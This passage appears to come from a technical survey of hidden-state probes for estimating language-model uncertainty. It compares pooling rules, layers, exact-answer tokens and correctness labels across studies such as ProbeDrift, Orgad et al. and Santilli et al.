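Internal Variance reduces the relations between layers to two numbers. Other work from 2026 keeps more of the pattern. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare every layer with every other at a chosen token, such as the last one of the answer. The method has four steps:

1. Take the token's hidden state after each layer, divide it by a temperature τ, and apply softmax across its coordinates. The result p_l is a list of positive numbers that sum to 1.
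2. For every pair of layers i and j, compute S(i, j), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_i from p_j.
3. Optionally rescale each value to 1 − exp(−αS), which brings large divergences closer together.
4. Give the whole table of values to a classifier made of gradient-boosted decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

The divergence depends on direction, so the table keeps both values for each pair. For example, with p_i = (0.9, 0.1) and p_j = (0.5, 0.5), S(i, j) is 0.37 but S(j, i) is 0.51. The table for a 32-layer model has 1,024 values, a quarter as many as one hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. The 32 values that compare a layer with itself are always 0.

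Badash and colleagues compared their method with linear probes on hidden states, on datasets ranging from trivia and maths to film reviews. They report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking and has a chance level that depends on how common errors are. They also report a Brier score, defined here as 1 minus the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label, so higher is better. The table shows how many percentage points their method gains or loses relative to the linear probes.

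| Model | AUPRC, same dataset | AUPRC, new dataset | Brier, same dataset | Brier, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 | +4.88 | +21.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 | +1.52 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 | +3.38 | +4.28 |

The results resemble those for Internal Variance, with a small loss on familiar data and a gain elsewhere, but ranking improves by at most three points. The Brier score, which also measures calibration, improves more, though some of that improvement may come from the classifier. A linear probe can produce extreme probabilities when an unfamiliar input makes w·f very large, whereas decision trees can only return combinations of values they learned in training. Training the same trees on hidden states, or a linear probe on the divergences, would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the signal.

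Badash and colleagues also trained on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested on a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits. Over five datasets, their method had a mean AUPRC of 0.820 and a mean Brier score of 0.370, while linear probes had 0.800 and 0.317. Both Brier scores are poor, since always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. The ranking may still be useful after compression, but the probabilities would need recalibration.

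*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes the path by which the model reaches its final state. In each layer the feed-forward network adds an update m_l to the hidden state, and the running sum of these updates, s_l, traces a path. The method computes eleven features of this path at each layer, including:

- the size of the update, ‖m_l‖, relative to the average update;
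- the share of the total path length covered before layer l;
- the cosine between successive updates, which is negative when a layer partly reverses the one before it;
- coherence, ‖s_l‖ / Σ ‖m_k‖ summed up to layer l, which compares the distance from the start with the length of the path so far.

If two updates are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the path has length 7 and ends 5 from its start, so its coherence is 5/7, or 0.71. The cosine between the updates is 0. Doubling both updates changes neither value, but it would raise the log-determinant in Internal Variance. The path features are therefore insensitive to a uniform change in activation size. Two of the eleven path features are numerically identical, so only ten are distinct.

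A linear probe combines these features with maximum softmax probability (MSP). Its training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly 0. The remaining weights show which layers and properties of the path the probe relies on. This is much harder to tell from 4,096 weights on a hidden state.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* reports improvements over MSP of up to 21 points in AURC when the model may decline doubtful questions. AURC is the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over different fractions kept. The gains are largest where MSP is badly calibrated. The probe also receives MSP as an input, so these gains show that the trajectory adds information, but not that it adds more than a middle-layer hidden state would.

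## Experiments on combining tokens

After choosing the middle layer, a probe's builder still has to choose how to combine the answer's tokens. For short answers on data similar to the training data, averaging the tokens and using only the last one give almost the same results. The results differ more on a new task, and a rule that works on short texts can miss nearly everything the probe should detect in very long ones.

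### Formulas for the pooling rules

For a given layer, let h_t be the hidden state of answer token t (t = 1, ..., T), and h_0 that of the last prompt token. A linear probe gives each token a raw score s_t = w·h_t + b. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines most of the following rules for combining tokens in nearly this form.

| Rule | Score for the whole answer |
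|---|---|
| Last prompt token | s_0 |
| Last answer token | s_T |
| Exact answer token | s_e, where e is the last token of the words that state the answer |
| Mean | (1/T) Σ s_t |
| Maximum | max s_t |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest mean of s_t over any k consecutive tokens |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t = exp(s_t/φ) / Σ exp(s_j/φ) |
| Learned attention | Σ a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_j) |

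The softmax-weighted mean lies between the mean and the maximum, and the temperature φ determines where. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the mean is 1 and the maximum is 2. A temperature of 1 gives 1.76, and a temperature of 5, which McKenzie and colleagues use, gives 1.20.

In learned attention, the vector q determines how much weight each token gets and v determines the token's score, so a token can have a large weight without a high score. Learning both vectors roughly doubles the number of parameters.

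A probe on the last prompt token can estimate how likely the model is to get a question wrong, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because h_0 is the same whatever the model goes on to write.

### Pooling before or after the probe

The formulas in the table pool scores, which means that the probe first scores every token separately. A builder can also pool the hidden states and give the probe a single vector. With the mean and a linear probe, both orders give the same raw score:

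w·((1/T) Σ h_t) + b = (1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b).

This no longer holds once the sigmoid function turns raw scores into probabilities. Suppose one answer has two tokens with raw scores of 4 and −2, and another has two tokens that both score 0.5. The mean raw scores are 1 and 0.5, so the first answer ranks higher. If we convert each token's score to a probability before averaging, the first answer gets 0.55 and the second 0.62, which reverses the order.

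For a non-linear probe such as SAPLMA, it matters whether averaging over tokens comes before or after applying the probe. Stacey and colleagues average the hidden states and then apply SAPLMA once. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for multi-layer probes that applies the probe's network to every token and then averages the outputs. Both are "mean-pooled" probes, but they can give different scores even with identical weights.

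Even for a linear probe, scoring each token and then taking the maximum can give a different result from taking the maximum of the hidden states and then scoring it. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probe has weights (1, −1) and b = 0. The token scores are 1 and −1, so the maximum score is 1. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (1, 1), which isn't the hidden state of either token and has a score of 0.

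### Dilution and false alarms

The mean and the maximum fail in opposite ways on long text. Suppose a probe scores each token in a 200-token answer, with a high score meaning the text is probably wrong. The five tokens of one false claim score 0.9, and the other 195 score 0.1. The mean is 0.12, compared with 0.10 for an answer with no false claims in which every token scores 0.1.

The mean also varies with topic and style. A difference of 0.02 would be enough to rank the two answers correctly if every clean answer had a mean of exactly 0.10, but if the means of clean answers vary by more than 0.02, they no longer reliably show which answer contains the false claim.

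The maximum is 0.9 for the answer with the false claim and 0.1 for the clean one, whatever their length. But if each clean token had an independent 1% chance of a high score, a clean answer of T tokens would have a 1 − 0.99^T chance of containing at least one, which is 2% for two tokens, 33% for 40 and 87% for 200. To keep false alarms to 5% of clean 200-token answers, the probe could give a high score to only about one clean token in 3,900. In real text, high scores on clean tokens probably cluster, which would affect fewer answers, but the false-alarm rate would still rise with length.

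Intermediate rules reduce both problems. The next table compares the answer containing the false claim with two clean answers, one of which has a single stray token at 0.9.

| Pooling rule | One false claim | Clean | Clean, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, φ = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Maximum of 10-token rolling means | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

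The rolling mean separates the false claim from the stray token because the claim's five high scores are next to each other. It works best when the window is about as long as the claim. A window of five tokens gives 0.90 for the false claim and 0.26 for the stray token, while a window of 40 tokens gives 0.20 and 0.12.

### Mean and last token in ProbeDrift

Stacey and colleagues compared pooling rules on the three ProbeDriftLight datasets, using SAPLMA on the middle layer. The table shows the PRR for six models under two rules, taking the mean over the answer's tokens and using only the last answer token.

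| Model | In-distribution, mean | In-distribution, last | Leave-one-out, mean | Leave-one-out, last | Different-task, mean | Different-task, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
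| Falcon-7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

On familiar data, with leave-one-out training, the last-token and mean rules tie on average, with the last token ahead in three models and behind in two. When the training data come from a different task, the mean is ahead in all six models, by 0.12 on average. This gap is close to the 0.15 drop in the same models when the probe moves from the middle layer to the final one.

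Each score comes from one training run. If last-token probes vary between runs about as much as the mean-pooled ones did in the repeated Llama runs, the average gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for a single model is much less certain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean-pooled probe leads by 0.14 on a different task, but using its five-run average would reduce that lead to 0.06.

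For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean also scores higher than the last token on a different task with other correctness labels. The mean scores 0.38 against 0.33 for the last token with exact match, 0.24 against 0.21 with ROUGE-L, and 0.35 against 0.17 with GPT-5 as the judge.

Stacey and colleagues tested four more rules on two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. This table shows scores averaged over both models, and its last column is the mean of the leave-one-out and different-task scores.

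| Tokens used | In-distribution | Different-task | Both shifts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| One random answer token | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Mean of prompt and answer tokens | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mean of prompt tokens | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Probes trained on a random answer token transfer about as well as probes trained on the last one, although they do much worse on in-distribution data, where the last token has an advantage of 0.15. This advantage therefore seems to come from something specific to the training data.

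Including the prompt in the average makes probes considerably worse. With a 100-token prompt and a three-token answer, the answer contributes only 3% of the average, and the rest is the same whatever the model wrote. The last prompt token does better than the mean of all prompt tokens, probably because it comes after the whole question and the model uses it to begin the answer. Including the prompt does not hurt in one case, Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-5 as the judge and training data from a different task. There, the mean of prompt and answer tokens scores 0.36, slightly above the 0.35 for answer tokens alone. Under leave-one-out training, the same mean scores only 0.19, compared with 0.51 for answer tokens alone.

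Answers in two of the three test datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA, average about two words. When an answer is one token long, the mean of its token vectors is the same as the last token's vector, so it is surprising that the choice between them matters so much.

The training data may explain why the random-token probe beats the last-token probe on a different task. In that setting, the probes train only on summaries. The last token of a summary is probably a full stop, while the last token of a trivia answer is usually part of the answer itself, so a last-token probe would have to score a kind of token that was rare in its training data. A random token from a summary is usually part of an ordinary word, so the random-token probe would be less affected. Leave-one-out training includes other datasets with short answers, and there the two probes tie. This explanation assumes that the last-token probe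 doesn't use the end marker, which would follow both kinds of answer. Training on the last word of each summary instead of its last token would test the explanation.

If the explanation is right, the advantage of averaging in ProbeDrift has little to do with collecting evidence from many tokens. Either way, the results are weak evidence about long text, because only PubmedQA has long answers (37 words on average) and none of the rules transfers to it.

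### Exact answer tokens

When a model answers freely, most of its words don't affect whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" does. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, call tokens exact answer tokens if modifying them would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards.

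Their experiment has four steps:

1. Four models from the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B families answer questions from ten datasets, with greedy decoding and no restriction on the form of the answer.
2. A comparison with the reference answer labels each response right or wrong.
3. An instruction-tuned model, given a few examples, finds the exact answer within each response.
4. A linear probe reads the hidden state at one token position. Orgad and colleagues choose the layer separately for each position, using validation data.

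The fourth step makes the comparison fair by using the best layer for each position. The table gives in-distribution AUROC for two instruction-tuned models. Winobias tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to, and Math contains math problems.

| Token | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
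| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last answer token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last answer token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token is best in all six cases. Its lead over the last answer token ranges from 0.02 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.18 for Mistral on Math. These figures use the last token of the exact answer, which worked better than its first token. The token right after the exact answer did about as well as that last token, so the probe seems to need a position where the model has completed the answer.

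Orgad and colleagues also trained probes at every position from the end of the question onwards. AUROC is high immediately after the prompt and falls as the model writes the opening words. It peaks at the exact answer and rises again near the end of the response, though not as high. This pattern appears in nearly all the datasets and models, usually most clearly in the middle to later layers. It suggests that a probe on the last token misses information available earlier in the response.

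Using only the exact answer can also improve untrained scores, such as the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token, before softmax) among the answer's tokens. Restricting this score to the exact answer raises its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for Mistral on TriviaQA and from 0.75 to 0.89 for Llama on Math. It does not help on Winobias, where Mistral's AUROC falls from 0.59 to 0.53. Comparing a probe on the exact answer with a logit score over the whole response would therefore exaggerate the advantage of hidden states. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probe's lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04 when both use the exact answer.

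The main comparison by Orgad and colleagues has no probe on the mean hidden state, so it can't show whether the exact answer token is also better than averaging. In SciQ and TriviaQA as ProbeDrift uses them, answers are about two words long and consist almost entirely of exact answer tokens, so the mean over the answer is close to the mean over those tokens. The good results for the mean there are consistent with the idea that the words stating the answer are the useful ones. In a 20-word sentence, the two means would differ much more.

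Finding the exact answer also adds a step that can fail. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses GPT-4o for this step and reports an accuracy of 96.62% on exact answer tokens. It accepts an extraction only if the extracted text appears in the response, tries each example up to five times, and drops those that still fail. An operator can't drop a user's question, so the probe needs a fallback such as the last token. Calling another language model for every answer also removes much of the probe's advantage in speed and cost.

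The method fits answers that contain one decisive word or phrase, which a summary lacks. Orgad and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work, but suggest that a probe for summaries could use the most meaningful names or other entities. This would again require combining several scores.

Using exact answer tokens does not solve the problem of transfer between datasets. Orgad and colleagues took the best token and layer for each test dataset, trained probes there on each of the other datasets, and evaluated them on the test dataset. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but little of the apparent transfer remained after they subtracted the AUROC of an untrained score, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. The probes did better than this score mainly when the training and test tasks required similar skills, such as TriviaQA and other tests of factual recall, or different tests of common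 sense.

Even the above-chance figures are generous, because Orgad and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranks answers backwards still scores above 0.5. This is a reasonable way to test whether two datasets share a direction, but an operator without labels for the new data wouldn't know to reverse the scores. The transfer test also doesn't compare token positions, so it remains unclear whether the exact answer token is more robust than the last token or the mean.

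A probe on the exact answer token, unlike one on the last prompt token, can distinguish between different answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues had the models write 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick the one most likely to be right. This raised accuracy on all three datasets they tried. The gains were 30 to 40 percentage points for some questions that Mistral rarely or only sometimes answered correctly.

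### Comparisons from probes with other targets

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules, but for probes that detect high-stakes conversations instead of uncertainty. In a high-stakes conversation, the model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them only out-of-distribution, on six other datasets that include medical notes and real users' requests.

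Learned attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, with only small differences among them, while the last token was consistently poor. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means came close to the best rules on one medical dataset but were less consistent elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that using every token helps because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context. The plain mean also did best of these rules when training data were scarce, so it is a sensible default for builders with few labels.

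Learned attention can give the most weight to the wrong words. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, so the probe classified a high-stakes request as low-stakes. Harmless text around a high-stakes request can also lower the score. This happened when McKenzie and colleagues placed a request for help with harassing people after a request for a travel itinerary.

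Kramár and colleagues studied much longer text. Their probes use a middle layer of Google's Gemini models to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long test prompts are mainly program code, and the benign ones average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request comes at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

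| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
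| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The moving average weights the current token's score and the average so far equally, so a token's influence halves with each step. A probe with 20 heads has 20 separate sets of weights. For such a probe, taking the maximum over tokens means adding up each head's highest value, which gives stray tokens more chances to raise the total.

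All these probes miss between 8% and 16% of short attacks, so a test on short prompts would hardly have shown the problem. On long prompts, the probe that uses the mean misses almost every attack, and most of the probes that use a maximum raise many false alarms. The 200-token example showed the same two failures on a far smaller scale.

Learned attention doesn't prevent dilution, because its weights have to sum to 1. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each have 1,000 times the unnormalised weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 95% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks and flagged no benign long prompts, although they present the maximum as a remedy for the opposite problem, attention probes that flag too many long prompts.

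The windowed version avoids most of this dilution. It uses the highest attention-weighted mean over any 10 consecutive tokens, so distant text can't reduce a harmful passage's score. Adding long prompts to an ordinary attention probe's training data gives similar error rates but costs 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes perform very well when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

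The error rates depend on the alarm threshold as well as the pooling rule. Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on validation data that contained only short prompts. A maximum tends to rise with length, so a threshold that suits short prompts will be too low for long ones, but the mean's threshold may be far too high for an attack diluted by 900,000 harmless tokens. The error rates show that these probes fail on long prompts if a builder reuses the short-prompt threshold, but they don't measure how well each rule ranks long prompts. AUROC on the long prompts alone would measure that, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

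The type of label also limits how far these results apply to uncertainty. A single harmful request turns a long, otherwise harmless prompt into an attack, which is the situation the maximum suits best. Correctness labels for long answers don't always work like that. An answer with nine true statements and one false one scores 0 if the label requires every statement to be true, and a rule close to the maximum fits that label better. If the label is the share of true statements, the same answer scores 0.9 and the mean fits better.

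## Whole long answers scored as one unit

An answer of one or two words is usually either right or wrong, but a 50-word summary can be accurate except for one date, or accurate throughout but missing the main point. A probe that scores the summary as a whole has to predict a single label that covers both kinds of fault. That label may depend on the answer's length or wording as much as on its truth. Averaging over many tokens can also dilute the signal from a single false statement, as it did with the long cyberattack prompts. Token probabilities help little, because a language model that has made an early mistake often assigns high probability to the tokens that follow from it.

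### Probes on three long datasets

ProbeDrift's long datasets are XSum, PubmedQA and CNN/DailyMail, whose answers average 21, 37 and 54 words. The table gives PRR averaged over the three datasets, with AlignScore as the label in both training and testing.

| Model and score | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Different-task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
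| Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA, middle | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA, final | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MSP | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAPLMA, middle | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAPLMA, final | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MSP | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

On familiar data, the middle layer's lead is larger than on short answers: 0.12 instead of 0.09 for Llama, and 0.10 instead of 0.02 for Gemma. On unfamiliar data, both layers score so close to chance that the choice between them hardly matters. The highest score there, 0.12, comes from a single training run and is too low to be useful even if it isn't a fluke.

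None of the other methods that Stacey and colleagues tested did better. No attention-based, distance-based or hybrid method scored above 0.12 in any shifted setting. A ready-made probe that Obeso and colleagues had trained on 10,000 examples, with labels for individual names and other entities, scored −0.02 on Llama's long answers, although it was not built to score whole answers. The best two untrained scores, which sample several answers and check whether they entail one another, averaged 0.10 for Llama and 0.07 for Gemma. Unlike with short answers, then, there is no good untrained score to use instead of a probe on long answers.

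Changing the probe's design does not help either. On PubmedQA alone, averaged over Llama and Gemma, probes at eight layers score between 0.33 and 0.42 in-distribution but between −0.16 and −0.05 under leave-one-out training. When the training data come from a different task, one layer reaches 0.29. This is probably luck, because the layers tested on either side of it score 0.01 and 0.00.

The choice of pooling rule matters only on in-distribution data, where the mean over the answer scores 0.39, the last answer token 0.38 and a random answer token 0.21. The last prompt token, which comes before the answer, scores 0.23, so some of the in-distribution performance probably comes from recognising hard questions. Under leave-one-out training, no pooling rule scores above 0.01.

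These averages also hide a difference between the two models. When trained on a different task, Llama's middle-layer probe scores 0.19 on PubmedQA, but the average with Gemma is about zero, so Gemma's probe must score about −0.18. Someone who tested only Llama might have concluded that the probe transfers a little.

### Replacing AlignScore with an LLM judge

The near-chance results could mean that probes fail on long answers, or that AlignScore is a poor measure of whether a long answer is correct. To examine this, Stacey and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the answers. They allowed partial scores between 0 and 1 because binary grades would put nearly all the answers in one class, which makes PRR unstable.

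They first kept the probes trained on AlignScore and changed only the test label. For Llama, averaged over the three long datasets, the middle layer then scores higher than the final layer in every setting:

| Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Different-task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Final | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

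The middle-layer scores are still low and vary widely between datasets. On PubmedQA, the leave-one-out score rises from 0.04 with AlignScore to 0.32 with GPT-5, but the different-task score falls from 0.19 to 0.06. On XSum, the different-task score rises from 0.12 to 0.29. Using GPT-5 as the judge does not improve the scores on CNN/DailyMail, which has the longest answers. The shifted scores there range from −0.19 to 0.08.

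Stacey and colleagues then trained new middle-layer probes on GPT-5's grades. The next table compares all combinations of training and test labels for Llama on PubmedQA.

| Training label | Test label | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | ROUGE-L | 0.40 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
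| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | ROUGE-L | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 provides the labels for both training and testing, the probe does about as well in-distribution as probes do on short answers, and it keeps much of that performance on a different task. The model and layer are the same as before, so the poor results with AlignScore don't show that middle-layer hidden states lack usable information about long answers.

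Training on the judge's grades does not help in every setting, however. Under leave-one-out training, the judge-trained probe scores 0.31, while the probe trained on AlignScore scores 0.32 when GPT-5 grades the test answers, so all the improvement in that setting comes from changing the test label. The judge-trained probe also does better on a different task than under leave-one-out training, which is odd because leave-one-out is the milder shift. These are single runs on one dataset, and the repeated runs on SciQ varied considerably under shift, so the order of the two settings may be due to chance.

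The negative scores show that GPT-5 and the automatic labels give high scores to different answers. The bare yes or no answers in PubmedQA may explain this. A one-word answer shares at most one word with a 37-word reference, so its ROUGE-L score can't exceed about 0.05, and its AlignScore is also low. If GPT-5 marks a bare "yes" as correct when the reference supports it, a probe trained on its grades will learn to assign such answers low uncertainty, which counts as a mistake under both automatic labels. Comparing GPT-5's grades for the bare answers with those for the longer ones would test this explanation.

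GPT-5 also graded generously, giving full marks to 77% of PubmedQA answers, partial marks to 17% and zero to 5%. Fewer than one in four answers lost marks, and the PRR depends on identifying them.

Stacey and colleagues trained only middle-layer probes on GPT-5's grades, and they compared pooling rules only for probes trained on AlignScore. The most promising result for long answers therefore can't be compared with results from the final layer or the last token. Training a final-layer probe and a last-token probe on the existing GPT-5 grades would show whether the choice of layer and token, which matters for short answers, also matters for long ones.

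### How well the labels agree with people

To choose between the labels, one needs to know which of them agrees better with human readers. One of the paper's authors compared pairs of model outputs, seeing only the prompt, the reference and the outputs, and recorded which was better. The measure of agreement is Somers' D:

D = (pairs where the label agrees − pairs where it disagrees) / all pairs.

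A value of 1 means the label always agrees with the person, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs with no clear winner were skipped until each dataset had 50 usable pairs. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Label | SciQ | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.84 (0.68 to 0.96) | 0.84 (0.68 to 0.96) | 0.32 (0.04 to 0.56) |
| GPT-5 | 0.80 (0.68 to 0.90) | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.00) | 0.52 (0.30 to 0.74) |
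| ROUGE-L | 0.86 (0.72 to 0.96) | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.24 to 0.72) |

All three labels agree well with the annotator on short answers, but much less on XSum's summaries. AlignScore's D of 0.32 means that it agreed with the annotator on 33 pairs and disagreed on 17, assuming it never gives two summaries the same score. A probe trained on such labels learns from many wrong comparisons, and a test against them counts some correct rankings as wrong.

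GPT-5 looks better than AlignScore on XSum, but with only 50 pairs, the intervals overlap too much to establish a difference. ROUGE-L does almost as well as GPT-5. With a single annotator, it is also unclear how often two people would agree. Most importantly, the check did not include PubmedQA, the only long dataset on which Stacey and colleagues trained probes with GPT-5's grades. The in-distribution PRR of 0.69 shows that a probe can predict the grades GPT-5 gives these answers, but we don't know whether those grades are close to a biomedical expert's.

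### Length as a shared bias

Errors in the label do not always distort a comparison between methods. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish random errors from errors that are related to the uncertainty score. Let p be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and q the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. If the label's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

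measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (p + q − 1).

With p = q = 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.70 has 0.66. Both values move towards chance, but the better method stays ahead. That ranking is no longer guaranteed when the label and the uncertainty score depend on the same irrelevant property, which Santilli and colleagues call a mutual bias.

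Length is the clearest example. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the usual score, F1, is their harmonic mean. If the reference is "Paris" and an answer of n words contains it, F1 is 2/(n + 1). The answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, which is below a common threshold of 0.3, so it is marked wrong. MSP also tends to be lower for the longer answer, and the evaluation then counts that low value as a correctly detected error, even though the answer is right.

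The effect can be large even for a score with no information about whether an answer is correct. Suppose 50 answers are short and 50 are long, and half of each group is correct. A score that treats long answers as uncertain has an AUROC of 0.50. If the labeling wrongly marks 10 of the 25 correct long answers as incorrect, the score's AUROC rises to 0.60.

Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty methods, seven correctness labels, four datasets and four models. They asked the models to answer in one brief sentence. The ranking of the methods changed with the label. Scores based only on length were competitive under most labels that count matching words or compare embeddings, but came last when an LLM judged correctness. How MSP, perplexity and probes compared with each other also varied widely. The probes were linear and read the last answer token, so the choice of test label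 alone can change whether such a probe appears better than MSP.

To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, and neither depended noticeably on answer length. AlignScore's good reputation thus comes partly from one-sentence answers with a single fact to check, which are much easier to grade than summaries. The researchers recommend checking any judge against people before using it on a new task.

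In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured how much ROUGE-L can inflate the scores of existing methods. They tested six untrained methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three question-answering datasets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For Mistral on the NQ-Open dataset, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L to 0.584 with the judge. They report a drop of 45.9% because they divide by the lower figure, but the drop is 31% relative to the original score. Scores fell less consistently on Llama, where half of the methods scored higher on average with the judge.

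They also had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. They deliberately included many answers on which the two labels conflicted, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. In another test, repeating the sentences of each answer four times raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

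Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to be longer even when the judge supplies the labels, so the link between length and error does not come only from faulty labels. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets with the judge's labels. Eigenscore is an untrained method that measures how consistent the hidden states are across several sampled answers.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
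|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Mean length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, the length of one answer does better than perplexity and as well as Eigenscore, whose correlation with length is 0.89. This seems to conflict with the study by Santilli and colleagues, where length scores came last. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for exactly one sentence, which leaves less room for rambling when a model can't answer the question. Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, but the models often didn't follow the instruction.

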